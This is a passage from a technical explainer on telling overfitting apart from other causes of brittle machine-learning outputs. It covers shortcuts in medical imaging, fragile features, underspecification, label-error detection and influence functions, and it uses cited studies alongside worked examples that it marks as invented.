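| Run-to-run variation | Run the unaltered prompts again | Answers change about as often as after the alteration |
| Rigid scoring | Have people mark a sample of the answers | Much of the drop disappears |
| Flawed paraphrase | Have people solve the altered problems without seeing the expected answers | They disagree with the expected answers too |
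| Harder variant | Alter new, unpublished problems in the same way | The drop is just as large |
| Memorisation | Compare the wrong answers with the original problem's answer | The model often gives the old answer |

*PRISM* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of scientific papers, ran the original prompts a second time on the same 30 papers before judging the effect of rewording them. When it changed only the rubric for scoring how constructive a review was, the scores moved no more than they had in the repeat run.

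The checks work best together. In an invented example, a model solves 90% of a set of published problems but only 78% when the numbers are changed. Human graders find correct answers that the grading program rejected, which raises the second score to 81%. Removing altered problems with a wrong answer key raises it to 83%. The same kind of change lowers the model's score on newly written problems by 4 points, presumably because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. That leaves about 3 of the original 12 points to attribute to familiarity with the published problems.

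Whether a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance depends on the number of problems. If the set contains 300 published and 300 new problems, and the verdict changes on 15% of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many problems. A benchmark of 100 templates is far too small for this comparison unless the effect is as large as MetaMath's. Where the training text is available, tracing the model's outputs back to it can provide more direct evidence of memorisation.

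## Other causes of brittle outputs, and how to tell them from overfitting

Fitting wrong labels can make a model brittle, but ordinary image networks trained on nearly clean labels are brittle too. Other models score very well on held-out data but fail at a new hospital or with a new camera. A developer who blames overfitting by default may spend months correcting labels when the cause is that all the training images came from two places, or that the deployed software resizes images differently than in training.

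### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not elsewhere. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the task. Held-out data from the same source contain the same feature, so a shortcut raises the held-out score, whereas overfitting usually lowers it. The failure appears only on data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

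In a classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

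Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Within a single system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays. It did so partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other regions were enough on their own.

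Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut directly. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, held-out, same systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
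| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out data and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the held-out score was significantly higher than the Indiana score in all four unbalanced groups. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because Zech and colleagues stopped training when the score on separate validation images stopped improving. They also describe the failure as distinct from overfitting in the usual sense.

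COVID-19 detectors are a more extreme case. Several teams trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, many cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. They report an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on images from Spain. Since guessing gives 0.5, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

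They also tested other explanations. A logistic regression and a simpler network generalised no better, which is evidence against excess capacity as the cause. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so a change in the meaning of the label can't explain it. Finally, they edited the images. In one positive X-ray, they replaced the letter that marks left or right with the marker from a negative X-ray. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The network still classified the image as positive (its probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%), so the marker was one clue among several.

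Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do fairly well at both without looking at the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from either source. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment, can also serve as shortcuts. A map of the regions that influenced the output would not reveal that a network relied on contrast, because contrast isn't located in any particular region.

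### A recent case in pathology

Much larger models have not escaped the problem. Pathology foundation models learn from huge collections of tissue images and turn each new image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use for diagnosis. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. For every image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

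R = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre,

adding up each count over all the images. Only one model, Virchow2, had an R above 1, at 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, had an R of 0.74, and a simple classifier could read the medical centre from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to identify the hospital from a model's embeddings does not prove that its diagnoses depend on the hospital. The review describes an experiment in which a filter removed most of the hospital information from one model's embeddings. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnoses hardly depended on the hospital information. However, filtering may also remove useful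 information, because the hospital can be related to how severe a disease is.

De Jong and colleagues' analysis of errors is therefore better evidence. When a classifier based on similar images chose the wrong cancer, they checked which centres the misleading images came from. By chance, a fifth should have come from the same centre as the misclassified image, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 models, in which none was fully robust to differences between centres, though models trained on more data tended to do better.

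### Whether a shortcut is a kind of overfitting

Many writers also use "overfitting" to describe reliance on shortcuts. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) refers to "overfitting on shortcuts", such as when a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Overfitting and Generalization of AI in Medical Imaging* (Gadepally and Lakhani, 2022) lists unrepresentative data as one cause of overfitting. One of its examples is a network that distinguished chest from abdominal X-rays with 100% accuracy, apparently by relying heavily on heart-monitor leads and gown buttons.

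The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new case. If each patient is a case, a network that uses the look of a Mount Sinai X-ray has not overfitted, because that look carries over to new Mount Sinai patients. But if each hospital is a case, Zech and colleagues' network learned from a sample of two and fitted the peculiarities of both. A company that sells software to hospitals has good reason to count hospitals. Calling the problem overfitting then suggests the wrong repairs, though, since neither shorter training nor another million patients from the same two hospitals would help. The network needs data from more hospitals, or data in which the hospital doesn't predict the disease.

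### Fragile features that really do predict the label

Some features predict the label everywhere and are still easy to disturb. Prach and Lampert's artificial task, with its one tiny but perfectly reliable coordinate, contains such a feature by design. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them in real photographs. They

1. took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog,
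2. picked another class at random, say "cat",
3. used an ordinary network to find a faint change that made it output "cat",
4. relabelled the altered image "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and
5. trained a new network on nothing but such images.

To a person, nearly all the labels in this training set look wrong. Yet the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in a fixed order, so the visible content of each image consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. If ordinary networks rely on these patterns, they are brittle because they learned something true about the data, which an attacker can alter to fool them.

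The online journal *Distill* published several replies in the same year. Gabriel Goh found that the faint changes in the random version also carried some sturdier information, so the 63.3% overstates how much the fragile information contributes. The stricter version avoids this objection. Eric Wallace trained a network only on another network's mistakes, using no altered images, and it too did much better than chance on normal images. He concluded that the original experiment is a special case of passing knowledge from one network to another through its outputs.

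Preetum Nakkiran's reply is the most relevant to overfitting. He constructed attacks that fooled one network but did not work on others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing. He also devised a task with no fragile features, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones. A network trained on this task with noisy labels was still easy to attack. Brittleness can therefore come from either fragile features or overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues answered that Nakkiran's attacks fit their account because the attacks did not transfer to other networks.

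To tell fragile features from overfitting, a developer can train two networks on separate halves of the data, then alter images to fool one of them. If the same images also fool the other network, the two probably share fragile features. Quirks of one half, such as its particular wrong labels, should not cause the second network to make the same mistake, because it never trained on them.

Adding data is a slow remedy for fragile features. Prach and Lampert prove that if each of d input values lies between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands changes of up to δ in every value, then about 37 · (1/δ)^d examples are enough to reach 99% accuracy under changes half that size. For ten values and δ = 0.1, that is 370 billion examples. Fewer might be enough, but the result offers no reassurance for images with thousands of values. Under ordinary training, a model would also keep learning the fragile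 patterns from the extra data, because they do predict the label.

### Underspecification

The data often do not determine which function a model should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a rate of 0.3, as do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit data from the first weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

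Neural networks have millions of parameters, and many different settings of them can fit the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting values. On the ordinary test images, accuracy was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, it was about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. At that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, and a developer could not tell from the ordinary test scores which copies would do better.

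Overfitted models also differ from one training run to the next, but much of that variation shows up in held-out error. When underspecification is the cause, retrained copies of a model agree on held-out data but disagree in stress tests. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend comparing retrained copies as a cautious check on whether a training procedure reliably produces a robust model, though this takes a lot of compute for large models.

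### Missing coverage

A condition may be absent from the training data. Training then doesn't correct wrong outputs in that condition, and the model's behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. Ben Braiek and Khomh trace such gaps to the way people collect data, since some cases are easier to obtain than others and a finite dataset can't contain every circumstance of use.

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) give strong evidence of the effect in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They found that networks trained on distorted images outperformed people on the distortion used in training but remained poor on others. For instance, training on images with random black and white pixels did not help with another kind of random noise, though the two look much alike to a person. The networks had enough capacity and had plainly learned the task, but their training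 lacked the right examples.

Missing coverage and shortcuts can both leave a model with a good held-out score that fails elsewhere. When coverage is missing, the subject itself looks different, as when a detector trained on daytime images has never learned how pedestrians look at night. With a shortcut, the lungs look the same, but the marker in the corner of the image is gone. A developer can distinguish the two by editing images like those in the training set. If changing only the marker changes the diagnosis, the model uses a shortcut. If no such edit has much effect, the next step is to replace some of the daytime training images with night ones, keeping the total the same, and see whether performance at night recovers.

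### Failures that learning did not cause

Some outputs flip because the input is a borderline case. For example, a detector might report a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, and its confidence might fall by 0.04 when the image is made 0.01 darker. For a person in full view, confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.86, and the detector still reports them. For a person almost hidden behind a van, it drops from 0.52 to 0.48, and the detector no longer does. Confidence falls by the same amount in both cases, so the flip is not a sign of unusual sensitivity. If several people disagree about whether the image shows a pedestrian, more training will not settle the matter. If they all see the pedestrian clearly, the detector's boundary is in the wrong place, and one of the other causes must explain why.

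Preprocessing faults occur before the model receives its input. In the Mount Sinai data, Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A viewing program that automatically corrects the inversion could show a radiologist a normal X-ray while the network receives the inverted image.

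Preprocessing can also affect what a model learns. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) is about software that removes everything but the brain from a scan. On stripped scans, a network detected Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.73. When the researchers reduced the scans to two tones, which removes most of the texture inside the brain, the AUC was still 0.68 at one threshold. The network evidently needed little more than outlines, and stripping software determines the outer outline. But unstripped scans gave similar results (0.72 and 0.69), so these scores alone don't show that stripping is to blame.

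Rounding can have a similar effect. In a common 16-bit number format, whole numbers above 2,048 come in steps of two, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large language model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the team rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

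### Evidence from repeated test sets

If overfitting were the usual reason models perform poorly outside the laboratory, new test sets should reveal it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the old test sets for years, and many people suspected that the models had come to fit those particular images.

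In that case, the models with the highest old scores should have lost the most, but the better models lost less and the rankings hardly changed. Each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.7 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had selected images partly by how many annotators agreed with the label. Each image had only a few annotators, so some difficult images were included because those annotators happened to agree. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

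These results rule out heavy overfitting to the test set. They are less informative about fitting noise in the training set, because that already lowers the score on the old test set. For the same reason, fitting that noise can't easily explain a further drop between two sets of held-out images.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison by plotting ordinary accuracy against accuracy under a distribution shift for a wide range of models, on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100%. The points fell close to a straight line for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from later years, and photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. Models trained for longer, or on less data, stayed on the same line, though they should have fallen below it if close fitting did extra damage under these shifts.

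The line can also be used to measure effective robustness, which Ben Braiek and Khomh define as a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary score. Suppose stopping training earlier raises ordinary accuracy from 80% to 82% and shifted accuracy from 60% to 63%. If the line predicts 63% for a model at 82%, the change produced a more accurate model, but its effective robustness is zero.

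Miller and colleagues found important exceptions, with much weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later trained models on Camelyon17 whose accuracy at the new hospital fell as their ordinary accuracy rose, as one would expect if the models relied on a shortcut. Attacks are another exception, since a network can classify 95% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack.

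Fitting noise can also break the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that when labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on ordinary data can do worse under a shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks on which the line holds are poor tests for shortcuts, because relying on a shortcut should make a model better on ordinary data and worse on shifted data. The line is therefore good evidence against overfitting as the standard explanation for mild natural shifts. For attacks, new hospitals or noisy labels, a developer has to investigate the particular model.

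### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once, and one can make another worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies shortcuts that work for most training examples but not all. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions, which is easier than learning the real feature. A smaller model can't memorise all the exceptions, so it is more likely to learn a rule that works for every example. DeGrave and colleagues saw no such benefit from smaller models and suggest that this is because Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare examples extra weight in training. Another reason may be that the source predicted the label perfectly in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, so there were no exceptions to memorise.

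The Feynman answers also had two causes. Rounding produced tiny differences in the model's scores, which changed the answer only because two continuations were almost equally likely.

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Comparing two pieces of software on the same file takes minutes, and asking a few colleagues to label the disputed images takes an afternoon. Retraining and collecting new data take far longer. The table describes typical cases, and a model with several faults will show a mixture.

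| Cause | Gap between training and held-out error | Pattern of sensitivity | Effect of more data of the same kind | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting noise | Usually large, small if benign | Jumps near mislabelled or odd training examples | Usually lowers average error, but can make attacks easier if labels are noisy and inputs lie close together | Correct the labels or stop training earlier, and see whether the jumps shrink |
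| Shortcut | Small | Strong response to one irrelevant feature | None, or the model relies on the shortcut more | Change only that feature in familiar images |
| Fragile predictive features | Small | Faint chosen changes work on most inputs and on other networks, while random ones do little | Little under ordinary training, more under adversarial training | Attack one network and try the altered images on another, trained on separate data |
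| Underspecification | Small | Differs between retrained copies | Little | Retrain with new random starting values and compare the copies under stress |
| Missing coverage | Small | Performance drops as conditions move away from the training data | Little or none | Replace some training examples with examples of the missing condition |
| Borderline input | Any size | Flips only where the two leading scores are close | Little | Have several people label the input and see whether they disagree |
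| Preprocessing or rounding fault | Usually small in development | Output changes with the software, chip or workload while the raw file stays the same | None | Run one raw file through both systems, compare the numbers after each step, and repeat at higher precision |

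## Starting the diagnosis with the training data

Once the developer has ruled out quick explanations such as an ambiguous image or a faulty resizing step, the training data are usually the best place to look next. Wrong labels, shortcuts and missing conditions all originate there, and people can check for them with an image viewer and a search program. The network itself is much harder to inspect, because nothing indicates what each of its millions of parameters does. Looking at the data can show that some images have wrong labels, but the developer has to retrain the model to show that those images caused the failure.

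The example used throughout this section, including its figures, is invented. A pedestrian detector trained on 100,000 street images misses people in light fog. Only 40 of the training images show fog, and 12 of those are near-duplicates with the same wrong label, but the developer doesn't know this at the start.

### Reproducing the failure

The first thing to check is the failing case's label, because the model may be right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. All 66 were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could correctly name another object and still be marked wrong. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object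 that no classifier recognised.

Changing the test labels can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors on KITTI with the original boxes and then with their own, more complete ones. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original boxes, fell from 74.7% to 26.7%. That of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes written descriptions, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects that the original labels had missed.

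If the label is right, the developer reruns the same file to check that the failure recurs, then looks for the smallest change that triggers it. Here, the developer adds simulated fog in steps to a clear image of a pedestrian 50 metres away.

| Visibility | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.88 |
| 600 m | 0.86 |
| 450 m | 0.31 |
| 300 m | 0.74 |
| 150 m | 0.66 |

The detector recovers in denser fog, so poor visibility can't explain the dip at 450 metres. The developer repeats the test on other images and finds that the dip is deepest on tree-lined streets.

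Tables of numbers have too many variables to search one by one. Prakash R and colleagues suggest taking the rows with the most volatile predictions, say the top 5%, and finding the variables whose values differ most between those rows and the rest. Alternatively, one can train a small decision tree to predict the volatility, and its branches show where predictions are unstable.

### Checking what the training data contain

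The next step is to count the training examples for the failing condition. Street datasets often don't record the weather, and a random sample of 1,000 images would contain 0.4 foggy ones on average. The developer therefore has to search for foggy images specifically, using weather records for the recording dates or a model that matches images to a phrase such as "a street in fog". This search finds the 40 images.

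The developer then looks up the training images nearest to the failing one. It is better to compare the detector's internal representations of the images than their raw pixels, since two photographs of the same foggy street can differ in almost every pixel. Of the 20 nearest images, 12 come from a single recording of a tree-lined street, and each of those 12 shows a woman at the kerb with no box around her. The developer should also look up the neighbours of a foggy image that the detector handles well. Without that comparison, almost any oddity among the neighbours could look like the cause.

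A search for conflicting labels would have missed these 12 frames because their labels are consistent. Such a search finds nearly identical examples with different labels, such as a woman who is marked with a box in one frame but not in the next.

A search for duplicates finds the 12 mislabeled frames. Comparing file fingerprints catches exact copies, but finding near-duplicates requires comparing representations. The 12 frames show practically the same scene, so the 40 foggy images contain at most 29 distinct scenes. Duplication also gives a single mistake twelve times its normal weight in training. The wrong labels affect 30% of the foggy images but only 0.012% of the dataset, so the overall error rate would look excellent.

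The same search should cover the test set. Here it finds three more frames from the recording, again with no box around the woman, so the detector scores well on them by missing her. Frames from one recording can end up in both the training and test sets when developers assign individual images at random. Assigning whole recordings prevents this. For text, developers usually look for long word sequences that occur in both sets, but this check overlooks paraphrases and translations.

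Wrong test labels can raise a faulty model's score even when the training data contains no duplicates of the test examples. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that, on test images whose wrong labels people had since corrected, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. The networks can't have memorised these test labels, so presumably the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, and larger networks learn them better.

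Finally, the developer traces where the images came from and how people and programs processed them. Annotators labelled only one frame in 12, and a program copied their boxes to the next 11. An annotator overlooked the woman in one frame, so the program left her out of the next 11 as well. The developer now has a reason to check every other recording that went through the same program. Adel and colleagues recommend checking the format, type and range of every data field at this stage. They warn that inconsistencies that don't stop the software can do more damage than those that do, because the system still gives a result and nobody notices the problem.

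Such tracing depends on records that someone kept at the time. The checklist in AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, covers whether companies check their data for missing values and duplicate records, and whether they document the source of the data and labels, who the labellers were and how the data changed over time. The framework also recommends keeping every version of the training data or, if that isn't possible, leaving the raw data unchanged and recording each processing step. Companies answer each item with yes, no or not applicable and provide documents as evidence. A completed checklist can therefore show an auditor that someone looked for duplicates, but not how many are left.

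### Searching for wrong labels

Having several people recheck 100,000 images is expensive, so developers use a model to select the suspicious ones. A widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*. It has three steps:

1. Divide the data into parts. Train a model on all parts but one, apply it to the part left out, and repeat until every example has class probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
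2. For each class j, calculate a threshold tⱼ, the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. For each example, list the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable class on that list differs from the label, flag the example.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "cyclist", which is a rare class. The model gives a person labelled "pedestrian" a probability of 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "cyclist". Confident learning flags the label because 0.55 is below the pedestrian threshold and 0.45 is above the cyclist threshold. Choosing the most probable class would not flag it, since "pedestrian" still has the higher probability.

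Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets and showed flagged items to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The table covers eight of the ten sets.

| Test set | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
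| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, only one in five were, so a developer who deleted every flagged example would mostly remove correctly labelled ones, many of them probably difficult and useful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also compared confident learning with human judgements on CIFAR-10, and found that the errors the method identified did not align well with those that people recognised.

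The method also misses errors, so these rates are lower bounds. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the 2021 estimate. Part of the gap may reflect different ideas of what counts as an error. Guo compared the new labels with an earlier human relabelling and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

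Human checkers can be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases, so neither was reliable alone. People also tend to agree with a suggested label. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects, the probability of that class rose by about 17 percentage points, although there was no such increase for KITTI's street scenes. It is safer to ask annotators "what is this?" than to suggest an answer by asking "is this a cyclist?"

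Label errors are harder to find in pedestrian detection data, because most of them are missing boxes. Penquitt and colleagues tested several automatic methods on real errors, and the simplest did best. It takes every box the detector draws where the labels have none and ranks them by confidence. On KITTI, at its best setting, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the boxes it proposed were real errors. On Cityscapes, another set of street images, the figures were 44% and 28%. Reviewing all the unmatched boxes would find nearly every error, but fewer than 2% of the boxes would be real errors.

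Both approaches could easily miss the 12 foggy frames. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but here it depends on the weather and the recording. Also, if step 1 assigns frames to parts at random, the model that judges one frame has already trained on near-duplicates with the same mistake, and it will probably agree with the wrong label. The developer should therefore group duplicates first and keep each group in one part.

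### Estimating which examples mattered

A wrong label may have no effect on the failure. Training data attribution tries to estimate which examples contributed most to a particular output, and the most direct way is to leave examples out. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a memorisation score,

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i),

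where "correct" means that the model gives the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. A score near 1 means that the model reproduces the label only because it saw that example.

Calculating this directly is impractical because 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1 would require about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was used to train about 1,400 of the models and left out for about 600, so they could estimate a score for every image from the same set of models, with a typical error of no more than about 0.05.

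About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang looked at high-scoring images and found both unusual examples and mislabelled ones. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. Deleting everything a model has memorised is therefore a poor fix, because it removes rare but correct examples along with the mislabelled ones.

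Researchers can use the same models to measure how much a training image affects predictions on a test image, by comparing how often models trained with and without that training image classify the test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, nearly 3% of the test set, that depended strongly on at least one memorised training image of the same class, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on exactly one.

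These scores understate the influence of near-duplicates. If a model trains without one of the 12 foggy frames, it still learns the wrong answer from the other 11, so each frame seems unimportant. When each model trains on a random 70% of the data, the chance that all 12 are left out is 0.3¹², or about one in two million. To measure their combined influence, the developer has to remove the whole group at once.

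### Influence functions

Retraining without each example in turn is usually infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so researchers also use a calculation that needs only the finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from statistics. The influence of a training example z on a test case is

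I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here, L is the loss, and ∇L(z) lists how quickly the loss on z changes with each parameter. ∇L(z_test) does the same for the test case. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. An example has a large influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that changes the loss on the test case, and if moving that way raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly.

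With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n. A positive I therefore marks a harmful example, whose removal should lower the loss. Some papers reverse the sign, so it is worth checking which convention a program uses before deleting anything. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would become less confident in its prediction without the example.

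A model that outputs only the average of its training labels shows how the estimate works. Its 100 labels average 10, and 12 of them are typing errors with a value of 60. Removing one error lowers the output by 0.505, and the influence function predicts 0.500. Removing all 12 lowers it by 6.8, but the 12 separate predictions add up to only 6.0. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that removing a group can change the parameters too much for the simple approximation, and adds a correction. The same problem could arise when removing the 12 foggy frames together.

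Influence also differs from similarity. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, some training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different. A search for similar images would not have identified these images as harmful. For a simple classifier of all ten digits, the predicted effects of removing training examples closely matched the results of removing them and retraining.

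### Where attribution fails

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for deep networks in general. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They began with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could calculate H exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rankings of training examples by estimated influence and by retraining had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.51 without the penalty. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

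This is awkward for a developer who suspects overfitting, because the method works poorly on large networks with little regularisation, which are among the most likely to overfit.

Retraining is also an imperfect way to check influence estimates. On ImageNet, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the effects they measured by leaving out an example and retraining could themselves be noisy and inaccurate. Removing one image from more than a million probably has less effect than ordinary variation between training runs. A low correlation between the estimates and the retraining results can therefore come from a flawed comparison as well as from bad estimates. Because the reason for the earlier poor results was unclear, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined those experiments and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate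 the estimates.

Feldman and Zhang tried a much faster method, retraining only the last layer of a network on each random subset. The resulting scores could not detect memorised examples at all, apparently because most of the memorisation happens in earlier layers.

Later methods avoid some of these difficulties. TracIn (2020) uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up how much a training step on one example would have changed the loss on the test case. TRAK (2023) compresses the gradients and averages its estimates over several trained models. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), recent methods can correctly identify influential examples in deep networks, but their estimates are still "geometrically fragile". The paper proposes reporting a range for each example's influence that is guaranteed to hold for all data distributions within a set distance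 of the real one. For now, attribution scores are most useful for deciding which few hundred images to look at first.

### Tracing text back to its sources

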